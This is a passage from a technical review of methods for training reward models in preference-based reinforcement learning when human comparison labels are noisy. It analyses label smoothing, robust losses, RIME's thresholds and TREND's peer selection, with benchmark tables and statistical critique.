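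- The skipping teacher gives no answer if neither segment earns at least a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the same length of time.
- The equal teacher declares a tie if the two segments differ by less than that amount.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' algorithm with these teachers. Both algorithms did fairly well with ties and skipped questions, and on a four-legged robot these were even more useful than perfect answers. Both algorithms often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers.

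Conference slides for *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* report that a 10% error rate in B-Pref lowered performance by up to 20%. The drop varied more in Cheng and colleagues' runs of PEBBLE. Compared with correct labels, flipping 10% of labels lowered the average score by 7% for a robot arm pressing a button, 15% for a two-legged walker and 53% for a four-legged robot.

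To compare the borrowed methods, they raised the error rate to 30% on four tasks. The numbers of comparisons differ greatly.

| Task | Comparisons | Per feedback session | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two-legged robot walks) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Quadruped (four-legged robot walks) | 4,000 | 400 | 10 |
| Button Press (robot arm) | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Hammer (robot arm) | 80,000 | 400 | 200 |

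Each segment lasts 50 time steps, and the program requests labels for pairs on which three reward models disagree. The reward for a single step lies between −1 and 1, so the margin, the difference between two segments' total rewards, can reach 100. Under all of the losses, a much smaller margin is enough for a nearly certain prediction.

### One mislabelled comparison under each method

Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label. The naive loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the margin has size 1 − p. The table shows the size of the gradient from one label under each method, for a pair that the model already orders correctly.

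| Training | Margin 2, correct label | Margin 2, flipped label | Margin 5, correct label | Margin 5, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Label smoothing | 0.069 | 0.831 | 0.043, in the wrong direction | 0.943 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.119 | 0.351 | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| Adaptive denoising training | 0.119 | 0.881, or 0 if dropped | 0.007 | 0.993, or 0 if dropped |

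**Label smoothing** replaces a label y, which is 1 or 0, with (1 − r)y + r/2. Cheng and colleagues set r to 0.1, so the targets become 0.95 and 0.05. This weakens the pull of a flipped label slightly and that of a correct label much more. At a margin of 2, a flipped label pulls as hard as 12 correct ones, compared with about 7 in naive training. Once the margin passes 2.9, the model's certainty exceeds the 95% target, so even correct labels push the margin back down.

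Flipped labels already pull predictions toward one half, and on average smoothing pulls them further. If the teacher would always prefer A but flips 30% of its answers, naive training moves the prediction toward 0.70, and smoothing moves it toward 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.05, or 0.68. Any benefit from smoothing has to come from discouraging the network from memorising individual labels.

Lee and colleagues had tried label smoothing earlier, in an appendix to B-Pref. They trained a walker with PEBBLE on 500 comparisons from the mistake teacher and found that smoothing brought only marginal gains. They used the target 0.9y + 0.05, citing Christiano and colleagues. But Christiano and colleagues applied those two numbers to the model's prediction, which is a forward correction and widens the margins, whereas applying them to the label narrows the margins. When A is preferred in 70% of labels, the forward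 correction gives a margin of 0.96, naive training 0.85 and smoothing 0.75.

**Mean absolute error** uses the loss 1 − p. It is a symmetric loss, so uniform flips at any rate below one half do not change which model is best. If the model gives probability s to the correct answer, the average loss over flips is

(1 − ε)(1 − s) + εs = ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − s)

The first term does not depend on the model, and the second is the clean loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε. That factor still matters when data are limited. At ε = 0.3, the average gradient toward the right order falls to 0.4 of its clean size, while the gradients from individual labels stay as large as before and can point in either direction. PEBBLE's optimiser rescales its steps, so it largely compensates for smaller gradients, but it can't remove the variation between them. If the model has seen only five comparisons of some kind of behaviour,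 there is a 16% chance that most of their labels are wrong, and in that case no symmetric loss can find the right order from them.

The gradient of this loss is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the model is undecided and shrinks as the model becomes sure of either answer. This limits the damage from flipped labels when the model is right, but it also slows the correction of confident mistakes. If the model wrongly prefers B by a margin of 5, a correct label produces a gradient of 0.007, compared with 0.993 in naive training. In preference-based RL, this slow correction is a risk whenever the policy starts producing a new kind of behaviour, because the reward model's first predictions about it may be both confident and wrong.

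**Truncated cross-entropy** is a compromise between the two. The naive loss −ln p equals an endless sum, (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 and so on. Keeping only the first term gives the mean absolute error. Cheng and colleagues kept four terms, so the loss cannot exceed 2.08, and its gradient is

(1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)⁴)

Under this loss, a flipped label never outweighs more than four correct ones on the same pair, however wide the margin. Labels to which the model gives a probability of about one third have the most influence. The loss is not symmetric, so flips still bias the margins, though less than in naive training. If the teacher always orders a pair the same way but 30% of the labels are flipped, naive training settles at a margin of 0.85 and the truncated loss at about 1.4.

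**Adaptive denoising training** was developed for recommendation systems, which learn from clicks and similar signals. At training iteration t, it ranks the comparisons by their naive loss and drops the share with the largest losses, where

share dropped = min(γt, 0.3)

Cheng and colleagues set γ to 0.003 for the walking robots, so the share reaches 30% after 100 iterations, and to 0.0003 for the robot arm, where it takes 1,000. The slow start lets the model learn the general pattern before it begins rejecting labels. The method redoes the ranking at every iteration, so a dropped comparison can return later.

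How much this helps depends on how many of the labels with the largest losses are wrong. If 80% of the dropped labels are wrong, the error rate among the remaining ones falls from 30% to under 9%. If the method drops labels at random, the error rate stays at 30% and the dataset shrinks by nearly a third. The cap of 0.3 also equals the true error rate, which someone collecting labels from people would have to guess. The other three methods were not given this rate.

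### The scores

The table gives means and standard deviations. The top row shows PEBBLE with correct labels for reference. For error rates below 20%, Cheng and colleagues used half as many comparisons, or a quarter as many on Hammer.

| Training | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button Press (% success) | Hammer (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, correct labels | 877 ± 44 | 620 ± 194 | 100 ± 0 | 37.5 ± 45.0 |
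| Naive, 30% flipped | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22.0 ± 13.8 | 8.6 ± 4.8 |
| Label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 | 27.8 ± 21.0 | 4.2 ± 2.3 |
| Mean absolute error | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71.2 ± 31.0 | 17.8 ± 26.9 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 | 36.0 ± 35.2 | 20.2 ± 31.4 |
| Adaptive denoising training | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74.1 ± 20.9 | 37.6 ± 26.1 |
| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 | 80.0 ± 27.7 | 58.5 ± 42.0 |

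Label smoothing did not help. It scored below naive training on three tasks, and its small lead on Button Press is well within the variation between runs. The other three methods had higher averages than naive training on every task. On Button Press, changing only the loss, to the mean absolute error, more than tripled the success rate. The results in this table suggest that noisy-label methods as a class do not transfer poorly to preference data.

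The naive baseline on Quadruped is probably too low. Its score of 125 and its standard deviation both match those an appendix reports for 2,000 comparisons. For the full 4,000, the appendix reports 165 ± 35. The three successful methods still beat that score, but by less.

The standard deviations are a bigger concern. The paper's standard is ten runs per task, but several of these scores also appear in tables based on five. Assuming five runs and the higher Quadruped baseline, only five of the twelve improvements exceed two standard errors: adaptive denoising on both arm tasks, mean absolute error on Quadruped and Button Press, and truncated cross-entropy on Quadruped. No improvement on Walker is that large. Mean absolute error has a standard deviation of 295 around a mean of 453 there, so some runs must have gone well and others badly. Early mistakes that the fading gradient could not repair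 would produce this pattern, but Cheng and colleagues did not examine individual runs.

By the same standard, RIME did not clearly beat adaptive denoising on any task. The two are 6 points apart on Quadruped, where training with correct labels scores 620, and 6 percentage points apart on Button Press. RIME's average is higher on all four tasks, and the gaps on Walker and Hammer may well be real. But Cheng and colleagues compared different settings of RIME on Walker under the same conditions as this test, while they report only one setting for each borrowed method. They attribute RIME's lead to a loss threshold that adapts to new behaviour during training. Adaptive denoising lacks that feature but, with a well-chosen cap, came close to RIME on Quadruped and Button Press.

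Every run involved both small samples and distribution shift, so the test cannot separate their effects. The improvements look largest on the arm tasks, which had 5 to 80 times as many comparisons as the walking tasks. More data may have made the methods work better. But the arm tasks also spread their comparisons over 200 sessions instead of ten, so the last session made up only 0.5% of the dataset, compared with 10% on the walking tasks. New behaviour therefore reached the reward model more gradually. The tasks also differ in difficulty.

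Separating the effect of small samples from that of non-i.i.d. data would require a second set of runs with the same number of comparisons, all drawn from one fixed policy. It would also help to measure how often the reward model orders pairs correctly. Cheng and colleagues scored only the final policy, which can be much better even when the reward model is only slightly better, because a better reward model can lead to better behaviour and so to more useful comparisons.

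### More errors and more comparisons

Cheng and colleagues varied the number of comparisons for RIME and naive training, but not for the four borrowed methods. RIME is a small-loss selection method with some additions, so it can partly stand in for other small-loss methods. They doubled the number of comparisons by doubling the size of each feedback session and keeping the number of sessions the same. Changing the number of comparisons this way isolates the effect of sample size better than comparing tasks does. The table shows means and standard deviations over five runs.

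| Task and error rate | Naive, fewer comparisons | Naive, twice as many | RIME, fewer comparisons | RIME, twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (500 or 1,000), 10% | 749 ± 123 | – | 909 ± 132 | – |
| Walker, 20% | 490 ± 252 | 656 ± 158 | 806 ± 162 | 894 ± 80 |
| Walker, 30% | 230 ± 172 | 431 ± 157 | 493 ± 91 | 741 ± 139 |
| Quadruped (2,000 or 4,000), 10% | 292 ± 166 | – | 484 ± 166 | – |
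| Quadruped, 20% | 171 ± 26 | 212 ± 47 | 400 ± 166 | 477 ± 152 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 125 ± 38 | 165 ± 35 | 117 ± 24 | 301 ± 184 |
| Button Press (10,000 or 20,000), 10% | 93.1 ± 10.6 | – | 99.9 ± 0.3 | – |
| Button Press, 20% | 21.6 ± 15.3 | 26.2 ± 35.7 | 92.2 ± 15.6 | 93.4 ± 13.6 |
| Button Press, 30% | 17.8 ± 25.2 | 22.0 ± 13.8 | 38.8 ± 33.8 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

At a 30% error rate, small samples reduced RIME's advantage over naive training. With the smaller datasets, RIME led by 263 points on Walker and 21 percentage points on Button Press, but trailed by 8 points on Quadruped. With twice as many comparisons, it led by 310 points on Walker, 58 percentage points on Button Press and 136 points on Quadruped.

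The same pattern is stronger on Hammer. With 20,000 comparisons, RIME succeeded 1.8% of the time and naive training 15.7%. With 80,000, RIME succeeded 58.5% of the time and naive training 8.6%. These differences come from a few noisy runs, but the pattern is consistent. A selection method needs a minimum amount of data to distinguish wrong labels from right ones, and with less it can do worse than naive training.

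The pattern disappears at a 20% error rate. RIME already had a large lead with the smaller datasets, and doubling their size increased the lead on one task and reduced it on two. Five hundred comparisons were enough for Walker. The minimum number of comparisons therefore depends heavily on the error rate and the task, and "limited sample sizes" cannot be a general reason for methods of this kind to fail.

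Small samples also don't explain all the damage to naive training. By the effective-sample-size rule, doubling the comparisons should roughly make up for a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. But on Button Press, naive training fell from 93.1% success with 10,000 comparisons at 10% error to 26.2% with 20,000 at 20% error. RIME still reached 93.4% with 20,000 comparisons at the higher error rate, so the labels must have carried enough information to learn the task. The rule fits the Walker results better, as naive training fell only from 749 to 656.

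More data also helps little when the error rate is high enough. With 40% of labels flipped, RIME scored 498 on Walker with 1,000 comparisons, 501 with 5,000 and 555 with 10,000. By the same rule, 10,000 comparisons at a 40% error rate hold two and a half times as much information as 1,000 at 30%, yet RIME scored higher, 741, with the smaller dataset.

### Blending comparisons

Label smoothing represents regularisation poorly because it moves predictions in the same direction as the noise, which mixup does not do. In its general form, mixup draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and trains on λ times one example plus 1 − λ times another, blending their labels in the same proportions. If a correct label of 1 has a weight of 0.7 and a wrong label of 0 has a weight of 0.3, the target is 0.7. Across many pairs whose first segment is better, the average target at a 30% error rate stays at 0.70,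 whereas smoothing would lower it to 0.68. The network rarely trains on the same blend twice, so it has little chance to memorise a wrong label.

Heo and colleagues (2025) adapted mixup to preference-based RL in *Mixing corrupted preferences for robust and feedback-efficient preference-based reinforcement learning*. They presented it as improving both robustness and feedback efficiency. Mixup seems well suited to small samples because it can create extra training items from a few hundred comparisons. However, the blended behaviour may be meaningless. For example, a posture halfway between a robot standing up and a robot lying down may deserve a reward quite unlike the average of the two.

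*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for the method, which it used as a baseline for a new algorithm. The experiments simulated four annotators who labelled separate pairs. In one experiment, a robot arm had to sweep a ball into a hole. When one annotator answered at random, all the algorithms learned the task to some extent, but mixup and PEBBLE finished below RIME. When that annotator instead reversed every preference, the success rates of mixup and PEBBLE stayed near zero. RIME levelled off at about half the success rate of the new algorithm, which reached about 85% by learning how far to trust each annotator.

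Hosseini and colleagues caution that neither RIME nor mixup was designed for an annotator who systematically reverses preferences. But neither method uses the annotators' identities, so if all four annotators see similar pairs, one who reverses every answer affects these methods in the same way as flipping 25% of all labels at random, and one who answers at random is equivalent to flipping 12.5%. Both rates are ordinary for a noisy-label method and lower than the 30% at which adaptive denoising and the mean absolute error more than tripled PEBBLE's success on Button Press. The sweeping task may be harder, and researchers do not always tune a rival method adequately when they use it as a baseline.

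## Selecting trustworthy comparisons while the agent changes

At a 30% error rate, Cheng and colleagues got their best results from their own algorithm RIME and from adaptive denoising training, both of which choose comparisons by their loss. The evidence for small-loss selection comes from image classifiers trained on fixed sets of tens of thousands of pictures. But a reward model in preference-based RL may begin with 100 comparisons, and every feedback session adds behaviour that was not in its earlier training data.

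### Why a low loss suggests a correct label

A network large enough to memorise every wrong label takes time to do so. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image datasets with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network fitted its training labels well, then fell as the network fitted the random ones. They also trained networks from 100 random starts for one pass through the data. On real data, the networks classified many images correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time, which suggests that the easy images share patterns that any network learns quickly. On random data, the images differed much less in difficulty.

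A reward model learns the majority label on similar comparisons before it fits the wrong labels, because the gradients from similar comparisons add up. Suppose 100 comparisons each pair a walking robot with a robot lying on its back, and 30 of the labels are wrong. Seventy labels push the model toward preferring the walking robot and 30 push it the other way. The pairs look alike, so all 100 labels affect much the same weights, and the model comes to prefer the walking robot in every pair. The 30 wrong labels then have a high loss. To lower it, the model has to learn details that distinguish those 30 pairs from the other 70, which takes longer. Selection by loss works after the model has learned the majority preference and before it fits the wrong labels.

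*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known method of this kind. It trains two networks with different starting weights. In each batch of 128 images, each network selects the images on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. The share kept starts at 100% and falls over ten passes through the data to 1 − ε, where ε is the label error rate, which the method assumes is known. The networks swap selections because a network that trains on its own selections reinforces its own mistakes, and the other network tends to make different mistakes because it started with different weights.

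The table shows accuracy on clean test images. The middle column is for a version of MentorNet, an earlier method, in which one network selects its own training examples.

| Dataset and errors | All labels | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% spread over all other classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% spread over all other classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
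| CIFAR-10, 45% all to one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| MNIST digits, 45% all to one other class | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |

The rows with 45% errors are the closest to preference data, because a comparison has only one possible wrong label. When 45% of a class's labels go to a single wrong class, the correct class leads by only 55 to 45, whereas if half are wrong but spread evenly over nine classes, it still has nine times as many labels as any other. On CIFAR-10, swapping selections added 14 points when the errors went to a single class and 3 points when they were spread out. If this pattern carries over, reward models trained on labels with high error rates should gain more from swapping than most image classifiers do.

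Han and colleagues also varied the share of images they dropped. On MNIST with 45% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 87.6% when they dropped 45% of the images, 97.9% when they dropped 56.25%, and 69.5% when they dropped 67.5%. Dropping 56.25% of 60,000 images still leaves about 26,000, which is enough to train on well, but the same cut would leave 219 of 500 comparisons.

All these errors were artificial. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared them with human annotators' mistakes on the CIFAR images and found that networks memorise the human mistakes more easily at the same error rate. People tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, so their errors follow patterns. Loss therefore probably separates right from wrong labels for a shorter time on human data than the experiments with artificial errors suggest.

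### How scarcity and new behaviour defeat it

An untrained reward model gives every label a probability near one half, and so a loss near ln 2, or 0.69. Differences in loss at that point come mostly from the random initial weights, so if 30% of the labels are wrong, about 30% of those selected by loss will be wrong too.

A simple calculation shows how good the model has to be before selection helps. Suppose selection keeps a label whenever it agrees with the order that the model predicts, and suppose the model's mistakes are unrelated to the flips. If the model orders a share a of the pairs correctly, the share of kept labels that are correct is

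a(1 − ε) / [a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε]

| Pairs the model orders correctly | Kept labels that are correct, ε = 0.3 | Kept labels that are correct, ε = 0.4 | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| 70% | 84% | 78% | 30% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% | 10% |

If a reward model orders 60% of pairs correctly, keeping only the labels that agree with it raises the share of correct labels somewhat but discards two fifths of the correct ones. These discarded labels are the ones that could correct the model's mistakes, and the rule keeps any wrong labels that match those mistakes. The kept labels never contradict the model, so training on them strengthens the order it has already learned. The model can still improve, because changing the reward for one kind of posture affects many pairs at once, and correct labels on some pairs can fix its order on others. With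 a few hundred comparisons, there are few related pairs to provide this correction.

The figures in the table are also optimistic, because the model has usually trained on the labels it is used to check. If it has started to memorise a wrong label, that label has a low loss and passes. Small datasets make this worse. Arpit and colleagues found that networks take longer to fit a larger dataset, and that the increase is much greater when the dataset contains noise (random images in their experiment, not random labels). A network should therefore memorise the noise in a small dataset quickly. The reward model in RIME consists of three networks, each with three layers of 256 units and so well over 100,000 weights. On the two-legged walker, it trains for 150 to 200 passes on at most 1,000 comparisons.

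Distribution shift creates a different problem because it can give correct labels a high loss, which more training on the old comparisons does not fix. Suppose the walker has only fallen over so far, and the reward model has learned that keeping the torso still is good. The policy then learns to take a step. A teacher compares a lurching first step with a motionless stance and correctly prefers the step, but the model scores the stance higher by a margin of 3, so the correct label has a loss of 3.05. A flipped label on a familiar pair that the model orders correctly by a margin of 3 has the same loss, so a rule based only on loss cannot keep the correct label and drop the flipped one.

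If selection drops the label on the new step, the reward model keeps rewarding the motionless stance, and the agent has less reason to step again. Selection therefore risks dropping the labels that the agent most needs. Cheng and colleagues' rule for choosing questions adds to this risk because it picks pairs on which the three reward networks disagree. When the networks predict different orders for a pair, at least one of them must be wrong, so the model is least able to check the newest labels.

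The same difficulty arises with language models when developers alternate between training the reward model and the policy. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected human comparisons in weekly batches while they improved a chat model. They warned that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on responses from a newer version of the chat model, so they collected comparisons of the latest version's responses before each new round of tuning. These new comparisons solve the problem only if the reward model learns from them, and a filter that relied on the old reward model's predictions would reject many of them.

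### RIME's threshold for flipped labels

RIME selects comparisons using a loss threshold, whereas adaptive denoising drops a fixed share of them. It computes the threshold from a theorem about how low the loss on a flipped label can be. Cheng and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the prediction. When the label marks one side as preferred, this divergence is the ordinary loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label.

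Assume that the loss on every correctly labelled comparison is at most ρ. The derivation takes three steps.

1. A loss of at most ρ means that the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ).
2. It therefore gives the wrong answer a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ).
3. A flipped label names the wrong answer, so its loss is at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)).

For small ρ this is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2, and RIME uses the approximation.

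| Highest loss on correct labels (ρ) | Lowest loss on flipped labels, exact | RIME's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.693 (ln 2) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

If the model fits every correct label with a loss of at most 0.1, every flipped label has a loss of at least 2.35, so any threshold between the two values separates correct labels from flipped ones. The two limits meet when ρ, the upper limit on the loss for correct labels, reaches ln 2, the loss of an untrained model that predicts one half everywhere. Above ln 2 the ranges overlap, and the theorem no longer guarantees that a threshold can separate the labels.

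The theorem is correct, but its assumption is hard to satisfy. A single correctly labelled comparison with a loss of 3 raises ρ to 3, and the first step in the walker example has a loss that large. New behaviour therefore breaks the assumption when selection matters most. The assumption also fails if the model has memorised a flipped label, because it then assigns a low probability to the correct one.

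Computing ρ directly would require knowing which labels are correct, so RIME instead uses the highest loss among the comparisons it accepted at the last update, including those whose labels it reversed. The threshold therefore depends on the model's earlier selections. At the start, RIME sets ρ to infinity. The exact bound would then be zero and would reject every comparison, but the approximation grows without limit as ρ increases, so RIME accepts every comparison in its first session.

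### Allowing for behaviour the model has not seen

To protect correct labels on new behaviour, Cheng and colleagues add a margin of tolerance. The full threshold is

−ln ρ + ρ/2 + βₜ × s

where s is the standard deviation of the losses and βₜ falls from 3 to 1 as training proceeds. The fall takes 60 training passes for the walking robots and 600 for the robot arm. The reasoning is that unfamiliar comparisons make the losses vary more, so s rises and the threshold loosens by itself.

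Suppose ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.8. Early in training, when βₜ is 3, the threshold is 0.94 + 2.4 = 3.34. The correct label on the walker's first step has a loss of 3.05, so it passes. Late in training, when βₜ is 1, the threshold is 1.74 and the same label fails. The flipped label on the familiar pair also has a loss of 3.05, so it too passes early and fails late. The extra term therefore does not separate new behaviour from wrong labels. It lets both through while the model is poor and excludes both later, when the model may have become reliable. Wrong labels also make the losses vary, so at a 30% error rate s is high whether or not the behaviour is new.

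A more targeted version would loosen the threshold only for pairs on which the three reward networks disagree, since disagreement is a common sign of unfamiliar data. Cheng and colleagues tried this on the walker with 30% errors, both by itself and combined with the standard deviation, but the standard deviation alone worked best. They attribute this to jumps in disagreement at every feedback session, which lead the algorithm to trust too much of the new data.

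RIME also reverses some rejected labels and trains on the result. It does this when a label's loss is above 3 ln 10, or 6.9, which means the model gives that label a probability below one in 1,000. It ignores comparisons that fall between the two thresholds. RIME repeats the sorting at every training step, so a rejected comparison can return once the model has changed. Reversal recovers data when the model is right but adds false labels when the model is confidently wrong. The model can easily become this confident because a segment's reward is a sum over 50 steps, so a margin of 7 requires an average difference of only 0.14 per step. A stricter limit of one in 10,000 did better on the walker, although the paper keeps one limit for all tasks.

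The last component, the warm start, deals with the first few sessions. PEBBLE's exploration phase rewards the agent according to how far a state is from its near neighbours among those already visited, and RIME also uses this phase to train the reward model. It rescales the exploration rewards to between −1 and 1 and fits the reward model to them by least squares. When the first comparisons arrive, the model already scores states consistently, though by how unusual they are rather than how good.

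Besides helping to select labels, the warm start lets RIME keep the agent's value network, which estimates the total future reward of each action. PEBBLE discards this network after exploration because its estimates refer to the exploration reward. The new network then learns from a reward model trained on a handful of noisy labels, and its errors can undo what the policy learned. Cheng and colleagues prove that an average error of δ in the rewards can become an average error of up to δ/(1 − γ) in the value estimates, where γ is the discount on future rewards. With their γ of 0.99, that is 100 times δ. RIME's reward model starts out matching the exploration reward, so the old value network is still useful and can adjust gradually as the reward model changes.

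### What each component contributed

Cheng and colleagues removed the components one at a time and trained five agents with each version. The table shows means and standard deviations. "Filter" means ignoring labels above the lower threshold, and "reversal" means flipping those above the upper one.

| Version | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button Press, 10% errors | Button Press, 30% errors |
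|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93.1 ± 10.6 | 22.0 ± 13.8 |
| Warm start only | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 92.7 ± 11.8 | 25.8 ± 16.2 |
| Filter and reversal, no warm start | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97.2 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 26.5 |
| Warm start and reversal, no filter | 886 ± 70 | 492 ± 188 | 89.8 ± 11.5 | 35.1 ± 24.1 |
| Warm start and filter, no reversal | 842 ± 107 | 693 ± 167 | 96.9 ± 4.0 | 51.4 ± 30.0 |
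| All three | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

The Walker results with 30% of labels wrong are the best evidence so far that selection fails when comparisons are scarce. With 1,000 comparisons, filtering and reversal without a warm start scored 26 points above naive training, which is well within the variation between runs. The warm start alone added 52 points, and combining it with filtering and reversal added 310. On Button Press, with 20,000 comparisons, filtering and reversal nearly tripled the success rate without a warm start. This pattern would be expected if selection needs a reward model that is already better than chance, because 20,000 labels can produce one from scratch even when 30% are wrong, but 1,000 cannot do so reliably.

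The warm start also helps when the teacher makes no mistakes. In that setting, RIME scored 959 on Walker and PEBBLE scored 877. Some of RIME's lead at higher error rates must therefore come from a better start to training rather than from handling noise. That share is probably small at 30% errors, where the warm start alone helped little.

An experiment in the appendix replaced the moving threshold with a fixed one, again with 30% errors and five runs.

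| Lower threshold | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 98 ± 92 | 36.8 ± 45.4 |
| Fixed at 0.7 | 179 ± 165 | 64.8 ± 26.4 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 256 ± 88 | 58.0 ± 41.9 |
| Fixed at 1.1 | 468 ± 186 | 49.0 ± 37.6 |
| Fixed at 1.3 | 325 ± 79 | 56.6 ± 34.0 |
| RIME's moving threshold | 741 ± 139 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

On Walker, four of the five fixed thresholds scored below naive training's 431, and the strictest scored lowest. A loss threshold below 0.69 accepts a label only if the model already gives it a probability above one half, so the model never trains on labels that contradict its current predictions. Early in training those predictions are little better than chance, and this selection mostly reinforces them.

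RIME's own threshold ended in the same range as the fixed ones, at 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button Press. Its advantage on Walker therefore came from how the threshold changed during training rather than from its final value. By the end, RIME also rejects nearly every label that the model disagrees with, since a threshold of 0.711 requires the model to give the label a probability of at least 0.49. Earlier in training, it accepts more of them. On Button Press, the best fixed threshold came within 15 points of RIME, a gap no larger than its standard error. A strict start apparently does less harm on a task with 20,000 comparisons spread over 200 feedback sessions than on one with 1,000 comparisons in ten sessions of the same size.

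These final values also show that the theorem provided little justification for the threshold by then. The tolerance term cannot be negative, so the formula can produce 0.711 only if ρ is at least ln 2, and at or above that value the bound no longer separates flipped labels from correct ones. RIME's threshold is better understood as a schedule that is lenient at first and strict later. Adaptive denoising training and co-teaching follow a similar schedule by gradually raising the share of data they drop.

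Neither experiment isolates the effect of distribution shift. A lenient initial threshold helps if the agent keeps producing new behaviour, but it helps just as much if the early reward model has learned little. Separating these explanations would again require runs with a fixed policy. If the moving threshold kept its advantage in those runs, the early model's lack of training would be the main cause.

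RIME did surprisingly well with five students who judged backflips, whose answers disagreed with the expert reward function on nearly 40% of pairs. Each student labelled clips for RIME and PEBBLE in shuffled order, without knowing which algorithm a clip came from, and each algorithm used 100 labels. RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. But in simulation, RIME scored poorly on Walker even with 10,000 comparisons at a 40% error rate. If the students' errors had been uniform flips, their 100 labels would have been about as informative as four clean ones on close pairs. The task may explain some of the difference, since Lee and colleagues taught a backflip with only 50 labels. But the students' answers must have held much more information than a uniform error rate of 40% implies, perhaps because most of the disagreements were over close calls.

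### Three reward models that select for one another

RIME selects comparisons with a single reward model, which averages the outputs of three networks. Huang and colleagues instead applied co-teaching to preference-based RL. Their algorithm, TREND, uses the three networks that PEBBLE already trains. In each batch, the first network picks the 60% of comparisons on which its loss is lowest, and the second network trains on them. The second selects for the third in the same way, and the third for the first. Different starting weights and a different order of the data keep the networks from becoming identical.

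Huang and colleagues keep 60% of the labels, which equals the share of correct labels at the highest error rate they tested, 40%. They also keep 60% at lower error rates, which discards many correct labels. A test of shares between 50% and 65% on Hammer suggested that the exact value matters little, though success could fall at either end of that range. An earlier version of the paper gives the share as 40%, which may be the share dropped.

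TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly. The agent first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. It then learns from the reward model, but a quarter to a half of each training batch still comes from the demonstrations, and a second loss term penalises actions that differ from the expert's.

On Button Press with 40% errors, neither ingredient was enough without the other, as averages over five runs show:

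- Naive training failed completely.
- Peer selection without a demonstration succeeded about 40% of the time.
- One demonstration without peer selection prevented total failure but did not produce strong performance.
- Peer selection with one demonstration succeeded about 90% of the time.

On the harder tasks, TREND beat the baselines that had the same demonstrations, including RIME, by about 60 percentage points on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer. The demonstrations alone therefore cannot explain TREND's results.

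Huang and colleagues also tested whether the swapping itself matters by letting each network train on its own selection on Hammer with 40% errors. This did better than naive training but worse than TREND, the same order that Han and colleagues found with images. This order is also expected when labels have only one possible wrong answer. The comparison covers one task and one error rate, so the size of the benefit of swapping elsewhere is uncertain.

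Because the teacher is scripted, we can count how many of the selected labels are correct. On Hammer, with 40% of all labels wrong, about 80% of the labels TREND selected were correct. Out of every 100 comparisons, it kept 60, about 48 with correct labels and 12 with wrong ones. It discarded about 28 with wrong labels and 12 with correct ones. In the simple model of selection above, a reward model would have to order roughly three quarters of the pairs correctly to select labels this accurately.

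Under the effective-sample-size rule for close pairs, 100 labels with 40% errors are worth 4 clean ones, and 60 labels with 20% errors are worth about 22. That would be a fivefold gain, but the rule assumes that the remaining errors are random. Another reward model gave the 12 remaining wrong labels a fairly high probability, so their errors are more likely to push the reward in the same direction and less likely to cancel out. Swapping helps because the network that trains on these labels may not yet have made the same mistake. But all three networks learn from the same comparisons, so they will often make the same mistakes.

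### What the demonstrations supply

Huang and colleagues describe the demonstrations as a guarantee that part of the training data is free of noise, but that part trains the policy. The demonstrations never enter the reward model's training set, which contains the same share of wrong labels with or without them. The jump from 40% to 90% with one demonstration is therefore not proof that selection lacks clean data and that the demonstration provides it.

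Demonstrations affect the reward model indirectly. An agent that can already move its arm toward the button produces segments that differ in ways that matter for the task, so each label is more useful and fewer are needed. The imitation loss also holds the policy near the expert's, so behaviour changes less during training and there is less distribution shift. Demonstrations also guide the policy correctly when the reward model is wrong.

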